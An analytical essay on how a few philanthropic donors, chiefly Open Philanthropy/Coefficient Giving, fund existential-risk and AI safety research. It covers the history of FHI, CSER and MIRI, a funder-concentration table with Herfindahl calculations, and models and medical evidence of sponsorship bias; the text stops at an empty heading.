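# Philanthropic funding and intellectual independence in existential-risk research

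## Who pays for existential-risk research and what independence means

Existential-risk research is the study of events that could wipe out humanity or permanently and drastically reduce its future prospects. Possible causes include engineered pandemics, nuclear war, extreme climate change, asteroid strikes, very large volcanic eruptions and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Many researchers in the field also study global catastrophic risks, a wider class of severe worldwide harms from which humanity might recover. They ask how likely each disaster is, what governments could do about it and why extinction would be bad, so the field combines philosophy with computer science, biology and policy. Most of them think human inventions now pose a greater danger than nature does. A handful of wealthy donors have paid for most of this research, and critics inside and outside the field have asked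 how freely researchers can think when they depend on so few funders.

### The field's organisations

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005. It was planned to run for three years and closed on 16 April 2024. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, a history by Anders Sandberg (2024), who worked there for many years, puts its peak at around 40 people, shortly before the pandemic. Cambridge's counterpart, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), dates from 2012. The University of Cambridge's *Ensuring the human race has a long-term future* lists its founders as the philosopher Huw Price, the cosmologist Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who also became one of the field's main donors.

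Other groups work outside universities. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000 to speed up the arrival of human-level AI, but from 2005 its staff worked on the dangers of such AI instead. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, which Seth Baum co-founded, studies the whole range of risks. The Future of Life Institute, which the physicist Max Tegmark co-founded, campaigns and makes grants.

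Policy groups are another branch, and some grew out of the university centres. The Centre for the Governance of AI began in 2017 as an FHI programme, became the institute's largest team and left Oxford in 2021 to escape the philosophy faculty's restrictions. Many of the people in all these organisations, and many of their funders, belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good.

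### The donors, from 2005 to 2025

FHI started with money from the technology writer James Martin. In 2005 he gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in the university's history, and a small portion of it paid for Bostrom's institute, according to Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*. Sandberg estimates that the school Martin endowed supplied 60% of FHI's funds between 2005 and 2016, the reinsurance company Amlin 20% and private donors 20%. His breakdown seems to omit the academic grants he describes elsewhere in the same history, so the true shares were probably somewhat lower. MIRI relied on a small circle of private donors, the largest of whom was the investor Peter Thiel.

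Open Philanthropy's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2014), a brief survey its staff wrote while deciding what to fund, counted seven organisations working on catastrophic risk in general and put their combined budgets at only a few million dollars a year. The two largest, FHI and MIRI, each spent about $1.1 million.

Larger donors arrived in 2015. Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, and FHI researchers won $1.8 million in the institute's first round of grants. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, gave the institute $1 million at about the same time. Open Philanthropy, which advised the couple on their giving, also began to fund AI safety in 2015, and its leader, Holden Karnofsky, built a dedicated programme from 2016. Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* uses Open Philanthropy's own records to count $330 million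 in grants to the field by 2023. By then, Open Philanthropy had long been the main grantmaker for work on extreme risks from AI.

According to FHI's accounts, Open Philanthropy gave the institute £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The 2018 grant was about three times the total that the Martin School, Amlin and private donors had given in the institute's first eleven years.

Tallinn gave less, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes mainly his money on the advice of changing panels. CSER had received over $200,000 from the fund by June 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk*. Outside this circle, the European Research Council awarded FHI €2 million for a project on uncertainty and precaution, and the Templeton World Charity Foundation backed a CSER project, *Managing Extreme Technological Risk*.

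The FTX Future Fund launched in February 2022, backed by the fortune of the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried. Its managers planned to give away at least $100 million that year and said they could spend up to $1 billion (*Announcing the Future Fund*, 2022). The fund closed in November, when Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, collapsed.

Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025 because its staff wanted to signal that they now worked for many donors. Coefficient Giving (2025) reported that donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna had provided over $100 million in 2024 and more than twice as much in 2025. The change may be smaller for existential-risk researchers, because most of the outside money in those two years went to global health, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy.

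### Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving

Moskovitz and Tuna keep most of their charitable money in a foundation, Good Ventures, which has no employees. Coefficient Giving's staff look for grantees, investigate them and recommend how much to give. Good Ventures then awards many of the grants, though several other legal entities, including donor-advised funds, award some.

The arrangement began when Tuna and Moskovitz teamed up with GiveWell, a charity evaluator, instead of hiring their own staff. The joint project became an independent organisation in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). For most of the years since, its staff have worked "primarily as outsourced staff for Good Ventures", according to Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025). Before Open Philanthropy was renamed Coefficient Giving, its *Governance* page stated that the couple accounted for most of its grantmaking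 and covered its operating costs.

The donors keep a great deal of formal control. Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure* lists two boards of four members each; Tuna chairs both, and Moskovitz sits on both. In practice they seem to delegate. Forbes India reported that Tuna does not usually talk to grantees, although she meets the chief executive, Alexander Berger, every week. In an interview, Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, she said that for years she had not fully felt her colleagues' urgency about AI and had let the people who knew the subject best set the direction. If that is right, a large part of the field exists because a donor funded work she was lukewarm about. It also means that a researcher with a Coefficient Giving grant depends on the judgement of a programme officer, who depends on the continued support of Tuna and Moskovitz.

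### Four freedoms

People who argue about intellectual independence often mean different things by it. It helps to split the idea into four freedoms, since a researcher can have one without another.

One form of independence is the freedom to choose questions. FHI lacked much of this freedom in its early years, when it was seeking academic grants. Carl Shulman, a research associate there, told Open Philanthropy's staff in 2013 that such grants often required the institute to move its work towards the funders' interests and away from its core agenda. The collaboration with Amlin, on flaws in the catastrophe models that insurers share, produced useful results but was not a natural fit, in Sandberg's judgement. Hiring also affects this freedom, because the choice of staff determines many later choices of topic. FHI's candidates had to satisfy appointment panels that included outside faculty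 members.

A researcher also needs the freedom to reach any conclusion, including that a risk is small or that nothing useful can be done about it, even though either conclusion would weaken the case for the researcher's next grant. Shulman pointed out in the same conversation that people who believe the risks are large are the most likely to write about them, so published estimates may be too high even when neither donors nor anyone else has pressured an author.

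The freedom to criticise colleagues and donors is the part of independence that is hardest to observe from outside. When an author decides not to publish a criticism, there is no record of it, whereas an unsuccessful grant bid leaves at least an application.

The last freedom is the ability to survive a donor's departure, which depends on reserves, other income and how long existing commitments run. ProPublica, an American news organisation, had received the first instalment of a $5 million grant from a Bankman-Fried foundation when FTX failed. Fortune (2022) reported that the foundation put the instalments due in 2023 and 2024 on hold, and that ProPublica's leaders told their staff by email that they would carry on with other resources. An institute with a single funder would not have had other resources to use.

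A host institution can end a research programme that a donor is still willing to pay for, as happened with FHI. Its main donor had not left, but the philosophy faculty froze the institute's fundraising and hiring in 2020 and announced in late 2023 that it would not renew the remaining contracts. A large part of the 2018 grant went unspent. Sandberg blames faculty bureaucracy but also concedes that he and his colleagues put too little effort into university politics.

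### Dependence, influence and capture

Anyone with an organisation's accounts can establish how dependent it is on a funder by checking what share of its income comes from that funder and how long it could last without the money. This dependence is not by itself evidence of the quality or direction of the organisation's research.

Influence is a change in what researchers do because of who is paying. Showing it requires comparing their work with what they would have done on other money, or with what similar people did without that funder's money. Influence can be benign and welcome, as when a donor's fellowship allows a philosopher to take up pandemics, perhaps to everyone's benefit. Campos and Schiff claim this kind of influence when they write that sustained funding let Open Philanthropy express its strategic preferences and ideology through many channels. They base this on how much it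 spent and the range of things it paid for, including courses, conferences, fellowships and new organisations. That is good evidence that Open Philanthropy was able to influence the field, but weaker evidence of how different the field would look without its money.

Capture is a much more serious charge. It means that the research serves the donor's interest in money, reputation or power where honest work would have turned out differently. Someone alleging capture has to identify the interest and show that the findings or omissions favour it. A donor who sincerely believes that AI is dangerous and pays people who agree has a great deal of influence, but that influence alone is not capture.

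Dependence, influence and capture can occur separately. An institute that takes all its income from one unrestricted grant and doesn't change its work is dependent but not influenced. A well-endowed department can produce one captured paper for a modest fee. FHI after 2018 is a harder case. Sandberg describes its money from Open Philanthropy as generous and unrestricted, and says it let researchers expand in whatever directions they thought would matter most. He also describes the foundation as "aligned with FHI's mission". A funder that already agrees with its grantees has no reason to give them orders, so the absence of orders is poor evidence for or against influence.

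### The case against a few donors, and the case for them

FHI stated on its first website, in 2005, that it aimed to become "humanity's best effort at understanding and evaluating its own long-term prospects". Critics point out that such work rests on moral judgements: what would count as a drastic loss of prospects, how much weight people who do not yet exist should have, and what risks people alive today may take for a better future. Reasonable people disagree about all three. The critics argue that when two or three donors decide which scholars can work on these questions full-time, the donors' own answers gain an authority that nobody outside the field agreed to give them. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, two researchers who have worked in the field, have made a version of this argument.

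The objection is stronger here than in, say, cancer research because existential-risk research lacks feedback. Nobody can study past human extinctions, and if no catastrophe comes, nobody can easily tell which grant helped to prevent it. Grantmakers therefore rely on indirect indicators, and Campos and Schiff note that these often derive from the grantmakers' own strategic views. A mistaken donor could stay mistaken for decades. Because events so rarely expose such mistakes, the field depends mostly on disagreement among funders and researchers to correct them, and there is less disagreement when there are few funders.

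Some critics say the field has already become narrow. Campos and Schiff cite Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson's description of AI safety as a "near-monoculture", but they attribute this partly to the rationalist community, an online subculture that formed around Yudkowsky's writings before the large grants began. On that account, the donors' failing was to expand an already narrow field, not to make it narrow.

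Defenders of philanthropic funding argue that the money was unlikely to have come from elsewhere. Academic funders like prestige, a track record, a clear target and a disciplinary home, and Sandberg says FHI began with none of these. Companies have little reason to pay for safety when the benefits go to everyone, and competition rewards them for moving fast. Governments have to justify unusual spending to voters. Tuna argues that philanthropists, who face fewer of these constraints, can back work that may take decades to pay off. FHI's experience is consistent with this argument. When money was short, it had only three salaried researchers besides its director, and they sometimes took on less relevant topics to pay the bills. Open Philanthropy's money let them set up their own teams with wide autonomy. A single large donor gave these researchers more freedom to choose questions than a mix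 of academic grants had.

Most of the people cited for this view gave or received the money. Sandberg warns that his history is not unbiased. Shulman's complaint about academic grants is more credible because it predates Open Philanthropy's support for FHI, but he made it to a prospective funder. The estimate of a few million dollars a year covers only groups working on catastrophic risk in general and excludes work on particular dangers such as nuclear weapons or pandemics. The survey includes a guess that government bodies were spending an unknown amount on several of these risks.

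Much of the dispute arises because the two sides compare the field with different alternatives. The defenders compare it with a field that has no such donors, and for the decade after 2005 they have the stronger case, because the research would have been smaller and, at FHI, probably less free. The critics compare it with a field that has the same money from more donors, and FHI's years of scarce funding provide little evidence about that alternative. Evidence of neglect in 2014 also doesn't prove neglect later. By 2023 the heads of the leading AI companies had signed a public statement on the risk of extinction, and the United States government went on to create an AI safety institute. Anyone who still argues that these risks would be ignored without these donors now has to show it for each risk.

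## How concentrated the funding is

Most of the usable figures on who pays for existential-risk research concern AI. The fullest recent list of funders is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November 2026. Manifund is itself a small funder, an online grantmaking platform that ranks second from bottom in the bulletin's table. It compiled the bulletin from grant databases, job adverts, public posts and private messages, and warns that many of the numbers are best guesses.

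### Thirteen funders of AI safety

Coefficient Giving is by far the largest funder on the list. Longview Philanthropy mainly advises wealthy donors. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in the AI company OpenAI, gave nothing to AI safety in 2025 but could be the second-largest funder in 2026. Macroscopic is a Swiss nonprofit, and the Astralis Foundation pools money from more than a dozen donors.

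The smaller funders are a mixed group. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) pools several donors' money for urgent grants. Schmidt Sciences is Eric and Wendy Schmidt's science foundation. Lightcone Commons lets donors share a panel of evaluators. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, began making grants at scale in 2026. The German investor Jan Beckers pays for the GTR AI Safety Fund. The Transformative AI Fund replaced the Long-Term Future Fund in August 2026.

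The amounts below are Manifund's, in millions of dollars. The shares and squares are calculated from them. A dash means Manifund gives no figure.

| Funder | 2025 | Share | Share squared | 2026 forecast | Share | Share squared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 72.2% | 0.5218 | 1,000 | 54.0% | 0.2916 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 0% | 0 | 250 | 13.5% | 0.0182 |
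| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 10.6% | 0.0112 | 200 | 10.8% | 0.0117 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 5.3% | 0.0028 | 100 | 5.4% | 0.0029 |
| Astralis Foundation | – | – | – | 100 | 5.4% | 0.0029 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 6.2% | 0.0038 | 64 | 3.5% | 0.0012 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 0% | 0 | 45 | 2.4% | 0.0006 |
| AISTOF | 15 | 2.6% | 0.0007 | 40 | 2.2% | 0.0005 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 1.8% | 0.0003 | 20 | 1.1% | 0.0001 |
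| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 0% | 0 | 11 | 0.6% | under 0.0001 |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | – | – | – | 10 | 0.5% | under 0.0001 |
| Manifund | 6 | 1.1% | 0.0001 | 8 | 0.4% | under 0.0001 |
| Transformative AI Fund | 1.2 | 0.2% | under 0.0001 | 4 | 0.2% | under 0.0001 |
| Total | 566.2 | 100% | 0.541 | 1,852 | 100% | 0.330 |

The 2026 column is the less reliable of the two. Longview's $200 million was a target on a hiring page it has since taken down. Macroscopic plans to give "up to" $100 million across all its focus areas, including animal welfare. The Lightcone Commons figure covers only its first round, and the BlueDot and Manifund figures are extrapolated from the first ten months of the year. Even Coefficient Giving's plans have changed considerably since March, when its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) warned that AI giving might not increase dramatically this year. By September the organisation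 expected to almost triple it.

### The effective number of funders

Economists measure how concentrated a market is with the Herfindahl index. Applied to funding, it is the sum of each funder's squared share of the total, H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ². Squaring gives large shares extra weight. A field with one funder scores 1, and a field with four equal funders scores 4 × 0.25² = 0.25. The inverse, 1/H, is the effective number of funders, meaning the number of equal-sized funders that would produce the same score.

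Coefficient's share of 2025 funding is 409 ÷ 566.2 = 0.722, which squares to 0.522. Longview's squared share is 0.011, and the other six funders' squared shares total 0.008. These sum to H = 0.541, which gives an effective number of funders of 1 ÷ 0.541 = 1.85. Funding from the eight organisations was therefore slightly more concentrated than if two funders had given equal amounts.

The 2026 forecast totals $1,852 million. Coefficient's share falls to 0.540, which is 0.292 when squared. The squared shares of the OpenAI Foundation (0.018), Longview (0.012) and the other ten funders (0.008 combined) bring H to 0.330, so the effective number of funders is 3.03.

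On paper, the effective number of funders rises from about two to about three in one year. Almost all of that change comes from funders with no 2025 giving in the table. Among the eight that gave in 2025, the effective number rises only from 1.85 to 1.95. About half of the expected change depends on one new donor, the OpenAI Foundation, without which the forecast is 2.40. The foundation's $250 million is Manifund's estimate, and the programme behind it also covers biological and cyber defence and AI's effects on young people. By 1 November the foundation had not published the list of grants it said in June it was finalising.

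The index also doesn't measure how much money is available. If Coefficient will not fund a certain kind of work, a researcher doing that work is left with the other seven funders of 2025. Their effective number is 4.1, so they are a much less concentrated group, but they account for only 28% of the money. *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety right now*, a post by someone who had just helped to allocate a Survival and Flourishing Fund round, offers a similar guess, that groups outside the scope of Good Ventures could reach about 25% of philanthropic capital. It also estimates that these groups faced a funding bar 1.5 to 3 times higher in that round.

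Jack Lewars, who runs a donor advisory and declares the conflict of interest, proposes a more practical test in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* (2026). He asks whether another funder could become a grantee's majority funder if the main one withdrew, and thinks that for many of Coefficient's grantees none could. Manifund's figures support this view for the larger grantees. Redwood Research, a technical AI safety laboratory, is due to receive more than $70 million from Coefficient over two years, according to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). That is over $35 million a year, and five of the thirteen funders in the table each expect to give less than that in total. All the other funders together gave 38% as much as Coefficient in 2025, and this is forecast to rise to 85% in 2026, though other grantees will already have a claim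 on most of that money.

### How much one organisation depends on one donor

A field's funding can be concentrated even if some of its organisations take nothing from the largest donor. If one donor supplies 72% of a field's philanthropic money, the organisations in it get 72% of theirs from that donor on average, weighted by size. Every organisation might get 72% of its money from the donor, in which case a withdrawal would cripple all of them. Or organisations with no other funder might receive 72% of the field's money, while the rest take nothing from the donor and would lose no funding if it left. The Herfindahl index for the field is the same in both cases.

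The post on funding opportunities put Good Ventures' share of philanthropic AI safety money at over 50%, and said the organisations Good Ventures could support often got 80% of their funding from it. The author shows no calculation for either number, but the second is more informative about independence because it describes how much individual organisations rely on one funder.

FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does technical safety research, shows how hard funding concentration can be to see from outside. Its announcement, *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, names five principal supporters for the commitments FAR.AI received in 2025, including Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and calls them a diverse group. Longterm Wiki (2026), a site that copies grant records, lists a Coefficient grant to FAR.AI of $28,675,000 over three years, dated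 September 2025. If the copy is accurate and the announcement counts the whole grant, Coefficient could account for as much as 96% of the total. The five supporters would then amount to about 1.1 effective funders. The other gifts may cover shorter periods, in which case FAR.AI's dependence on Coefficient in a given year is lower.

BlueDot Impact seems less dependent on Coefficient, which gave it a three-year grant of $25.6 million in 2025. According to Manifund, BlueDot's chief executive said in September 2026 that it had raised $71 million in all. The grant is 36% of that, but Coefficient's share is probably higher, because it made a further grant when it handed its career-transition programme to BlueDot that month.

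Open Philanthropy gave the Center for AI Safety $4 million in April 2023 but was giving it nothing when the post on funding opportunities appeared. The center was then relying partly on the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gave $1.1 million to the center and $1.6 million to its political arm.

Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) reports that many of its top grantees want only a minority of their money to come from any single source.

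### Biosecurity and nuclear risk

Manifund's table covers only AI, and much less data is available for the other risks. Coefficient's biosecurity grants rose from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025, and then to more than $150 million in the first eight months or so of 2026. The 2025 figure was under a fifth of what Coefficient committed to AI that year. But a small grant programme can still provide most of a small field's funding, so these figures don't show whether biosecurity funding is more or less concentrated than AI safety funding. That comparison would require a total for all biosecurity funders.

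Nuclear security is different because it is not one of Good Ventures' cause areas, so a researcher on nuclear war is unlikely to depend on Moskovitz and Tuna, but may well depend just as heavily on another funder. Longview, one of the AI funders, also runs a Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund.

### Why the figures are uncertain

Some of the money passes through more than one funder in the table. Manifund warns about this, citing Coefficient's support for BlueDot, but thinks it does not change the overall picture much. That looks right, though the overlap hides some of Moskovitz's influence. He became the Survival and Flourishing Fund's second donor in 2026 and is providing $29 million of its main round, compared with Tallinn's $34 million. He also tentatively offered about $5 million to the first round of Lightcone Commons. Moving both sums into Coefficient's row lowers the effective number for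 2026 from 3.03 to 2.87. Moskovitz's donation makes the Survival and Flourishing Fund less dependent on Tallinn, but also less useful to applicants who want funding independent of Moskovitz.

That adjustment counts donors, but counting the people who choose the grants gives a different answer. Panels outside Coefficient advise on Moskovitz's $29 million, so those decisions are less concentrated than the money. Decisions are more concentrated than the money when separate donors take the same advice, and Coefficient's partnerships team advises more than 20 people who give significant amounts to AI safety. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient's AI teams, claims that most of the new capital is waiting on a tiny number of advisers. Its author was recruiting and so had reason to stress the shortage. But Coefficient also reports that a typical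 grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator, so two people can decide where a very large sum goes.

The smaller funders also overlap. JueYan Zhang, who runs AISTOF, sits on an advisory board at Schmidt Sciences, and the head of the Transformative AI Fund is also an evaluator for Lightcone Commons. These ties don't prove that the funders all make the same choices, but they do mean that thirteen rows in a table represent fewer than thirteen independent opinions. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* counted five new grantmaking bodies since the start of 2023, but we can't infer much about concentration from that count without knowing their size and who advises them.

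Public records miss some very large gifts. Coefficient's grants database omits the $160 million it awarded to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, its largest AI safety grant ever. Totals also depend on what counts as AI safety. Manifund reached $409 million for 2025 by adding two Coefficient funds, one of which covers catastrophic risks more generally, while Coefficient's own total for technical safety, security and field-building is $351 million. Using the lower total raises the effective number for 2025 from 1.85 to 2.0. The gap is wider for 2024. Coefficient reports $168 million, but *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* found only $63.6 million from public grant data. Forecasts for 2026 differ too. Coefficient's *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists*, a job notice from earlier in the year, put the expected total for AI and biosecurity together at about $1 billion,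 whereas the September post put the total for AI alone above that.

Large grants often cover several years, and funders tend to record the whole sum when they commit it. Coefficient's latest grant to Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress, is $68 million over three years. Counting the full amount in the first year makes Coefficient look more dominant that year and less dominant in the next two, though Epoch's dependence on Coefficient hardly changes. Coefficient committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, so the timing of a few decisions can noticeably change the index.

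The total is the hardest figure to establish. Coefficient estimated in 2025 that philanthropists gave $9–15 billion to reduce climate risk in 2023, about 20 times what they gave to AI safety in 2024. Dividing by 20 implies $450–750 million for AI safety. Coefficient's $168 million would then be 22–37% of the total, well below the "over 50%" in the post on funding opportunities. If the true total for 2025 was also $750 million, and the $184 million missing from Manifund's table came from many small donors, the effective number for that year would be 3.2 instead of 1.85, a bigger difference than the improvement forecast for 2026.

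The table also omits funding from companies and governments. In October 2026, Nvidia promised British researchers $250 million worth of computing power over five years, which Manifund leaves out. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimated that four AI companies spent about $32 million a year on their safety teams, but the estimate dates from when Anthropic had 164 employees and must now be far too low. Such money should be counted when measuring how much safety research gets done. But if an independent institute lost its main donor, a company's spending on its own staff would not replace that funding, while a government grant open to outside applicants might.

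## How funding can steer research without anyone giving orders

A donor who supplies most of a field's money can change the field's prevailing views by funding some approaches more generously than others, even if every researcher stays honest and nobody receives an instruction. Researchers who already use the favoured approaches then publish more, train more students and gain more influence. This is a selection effect, meaning that the field changes because of who gets the money, even if no individual changes their view. Philosophers of science have studied it mainly in medicine, where the sponsor is usually a company.

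### Heart drugs and the model of industrial selection

*Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) begins with a medical disaster. In 1979 Bernard Lown, a Harvard professor, proposed that suppressing irregular heartbeats might prevent heart attacks, but he warned that the available drugs could be dangerous. His colleagues judged the drugs by whether patients survived, which took years. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle were more enthusiastic and measured how much a drug reduced irregular heartbeats, which took days or weeks and cost much less.

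Drug companies paid for studies that used the quicker measure, and arranged for Morganroth to chair a conference on how regulators should evaluate the drugs. His methods were the same before and after he worked with industry. During the 1980s the quicker measure became standard, even among researchers who took no company money. When Winkle noticed potentially deadly side effects and began more rigorous tests, the companies cancelled his contracts. In 1989 investigators in a large trial that tracked deaths reported that the drugs made patients much more likely to die. Holman and Bruner cite an estimate that the drugs killed tens of thousands of people, perhaps hundreds of thousands.

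Holman and Bruner built a simulation in which money cannot affect anyone's judgement, to address the possible objection that the money must have swayed Morganroth and others unconsciously. Twenty researchers choose between giving a drug, which works 45% of the time, and withholding it, which works 50% of the time. In each round, every researcher runs between 50 and 100 trials of the option they currently think is better, then updates their beliefs by Bayes's rule, using their own results and those of the colleagues they are in contact with.

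The simulated researchers differ in their methods. Two people who define success differently will get different success rates from the same drug, so the simulation gives each researcher their own success rate for each option, drawn from a bell curve around the true rate. The variance of that curve, σ², represents the diversity of methods in the field. In each round there is a 2% chance that a researcher leaves and is replaced by someone who has random beliefs but copies the methods of a researcher already there. The chance of copying researcher k is Eₖ ÷ ΣEₙ, the number of trials k runs divided by the number run by everyone who could be copied.

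The sponsor funds any researcher whose methods would put the drug's success rate more than a margin T above the true rate. With T at 0.03, the cutoff is a measured success rate of 48%. The money pays for F extra trials per round. If F is 100, a researcher who used to run 75 trials now runs 175. Colleagues see more than twice as much of that researcher's data, and a newcomer is more than twice as likely to learn that researcher's methods as those of an unfunded colleague who still runs 75.

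As Holman and Bruner raised F from 0 to 20 and then to 100, fewer researchers ended up choosing the better option, although none had lied or changed their methods to please the sponsor. The effect disappeared when everyone used the same methods, because the sponsor could no longer favor researchers whose methods suited it. Diversity of methods did some harm even without a sponsor, since a more varied field contains more people with misleading methods.

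Holman and Bruner then added a public funder that supported the most productive researchers, which made the bias worse. Company-funded trials helped the researchers the company favoured qualify for public money as well. The public funder reduced the bias only when it ignored those trials in judging who was productive.

One weakness of the model is that the sponsor knows in advance what each researcher's methods will show. In *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023) modelled a sponsor that starts without this knowledge and becomes more likely to fund a scientist again after a favourable finding. In simulations of 100 scientists over 400 rounds, the bias survived and was again stronger when methods varied more. But the sponsor had to make half its choices at random to learn, and one that backed its early favourites without experimenting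 failed to steer the field. In both models researchers keep the same methods for their whole careers, although Winkle changed his, so the simulations may exaggerate how completely a sponsor can steer a field.

### A worked example of grant renewal

An example with invented numbers shows how fast selection can work. A donor funds 50 research groups that use method A and 50 that use method B. The donor renews each A group with probability 0.9 and each B group with probability 0.6, so about 45 A groups and 30 B groups remain after one round. The donor fills the 25 free places in the same proportion, perhaps because the surviving groups trained the applicants. This adds 15 A groups and 10 B groups, so there are now about 60 A groups and 40 B groups.

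The ratio of A groups to B groups has risen from 1 to 1.5 (0.9 ÷ 0.6). It grows by the same factor every round, so after n rounds it is 1.5ⁿ. After five rounds it is 7.6, and A holds about 88% of the places, even though the donor renewed most of the B groups each time and never decided to abandon B.

The result is sensitive to the assumptions. In the rows with two funders, each renewal goes to one of them at random.

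| Change to the example | A's share after five rounds |
| --- | --- |
| No change | 88% |
| The donor renews B groups with probability 0.85 | 57% |
| A starts with 10 groups and B with 90 | 46% |
| Free places always split evenly between A and B | 73% |
| A second funder renews both methods at 0.75 and decides half of the renewals | 73% |
| A second funder has the opposite preference and decides 28% of the renewals | 71% |
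| A second funder has the opposite preference and decides half of the renewals | 50% |

Over five rounds, a funder's slight preference has little effect, but a strong one can turn a small minority into almost half the field. If free places always split evenly, A's share can never exceed 80%, however long the process runs. A second funder with no preference slows the drift toward A but doesn't stop it. Only an equally large funder that prefers B keeps the field at 50%.

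The 28% in the table is the share of 2025 AI safety money that came from funders other than Coefficient Giving. That row assumes they all dislike what Coefficient likes. Because their advisers and donors overlap, they probably offset Coefficient's preferences less than the row shows.

If grants last three years, five rounds take fifteen years. Open Philanthropy's larger grants began around 2017, so existential-risk research has had time for only about three rounds, which would bring A to 77%. When a budget grows as quickly as Coefficient's has in 2026, more places are created than vacated, so the choice of entrants matters more than the renewal rates.

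### When a spread of approaches is useful

This drift is harmful only if the field loses something when B shrinks. In a 1990 paper on the division of cognitive labour, the philosopher Philip Kitcher gave the classic argument that it often does. He pointed out that if researchers each join the most promising approach, the group may be poorly distributed across approaches, because each additional person on a crowded approach adds less.

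Suppose twenty groups are trying to solve a problem, and method A has a 50% chance of solving it if ten groups use it and a 60% chance if all twenty do. Method B has a 30% chance if ten groups use it. If the groups split evenly and the two methods succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one method works is 1 − (0.5 × 0.7) = 65%. That is higher than the 60% chance if all twenty use A, even though B is the worse method.

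Concentrating the groups on A is better if A needs a critical mass. If ten groups could not afford the necessary equipment and had only a 20% chance with A, an even split would give a 1 − (0.8 × 0.7) = 44% chance that at least one method succeeds, compared with 60% from putting everyone on A. Splitting the groups also helps less when both methods would probably fail for the same reason, or when strong evidence already favours one of them. A short deadline can also favour concentration, since a slow approach may not produce anything in time. Donors who expect dangerous AI within a few years therefore have a legitimate reason to concentrate their money.

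Kitcher argued that ambition can help keep researchers spread across different approaches, because someone who wants credit for a discovery has a reason to avoid the crowded one. A dominant donor can remove that incentive by not funding the less popular approach. Holman and Bruner present their result as the reverse of Kitcher's, because in their model the researchers' motives are blameless and the community still goes wrong.

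Kevin Zollman, the philosopher whose 2010 simulation Holman and Bruner adapted, concluded that the useful kind of diversity is transient. He found that a community can abandon the better option if a run of unlucky early results reaches everyone at once. Slower communication or more stubborn researchers can give the community time to test that option fairly. But as Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto note, Zollman also found that communities with both features never settle on the truth.

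More funders do not guarantee more varied research. *If You Had One Shot* (Arora, Hasan and Miles, 2025) argues that independent experimenters may herd towards the most promising approach. If so, one large donor who backed rival approaches could sustain more variety than ten small donors who followed one another.

### How sponsored studies differ

Medicine has the best data on what happens when sponsors have an interest in the results. Analysts usually collect the trials of a type of drug, sort them by who paid and compare the outcomes. The 2017 Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, by Lundh and colleagues, combined 75 such papers. Together they compared more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

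Lundh and colleagues found that company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as others to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 50 of 100 independent studies favoured a product, about 64 of 100 sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51), though the reviewers rated this evidence as low quality. They had only four papers on harms, too few to show a difference either way.

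Sloppy research does not seem to explain the gap. Sponsored studies did about as well as independent ones on most standard quality checks, and did better on blinding, which is keeping people in a trial from knowing who is receiving the drug. We would expect this if sponsors selected whom to fund, because the checks cover only faults inside a study. We would also expect it if companies compared their drugs with weak alternatives or left bad results unpublished. Sponsored studies' conclusions matched their own results less often, which looks more like generous interpretation than a difference in method.

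Oostrom (2024) compared trials that tested the same drug against the same alternatives, so the results could not differ simply because companies sponsor trials of better drugs. The drug's reported effect was 49% larger when its maker sponsored the trial.

Mixed funding may weaken the tendency of results to favour the sponsor. Among the 409 industry-sponsored trials covered by *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, results favoured the sponsor in 92% of those funded only by industry and 80% of those that also had other funders. The other funders may not have caused the difference, since companies may seek partners for different kinds of trials than they fund alone.

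*Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies*, an analysis of animal research on a common group of heart drugs, found larger estimated benefits in studies without industry sponsorship, the opposite of the usual pattern. Industry-sponsored studies still drew favourable conclusions more often (18 of 19, against 21 of 28), but with so few studies that gap could be chance.

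### How sponsors affect the choice of topics

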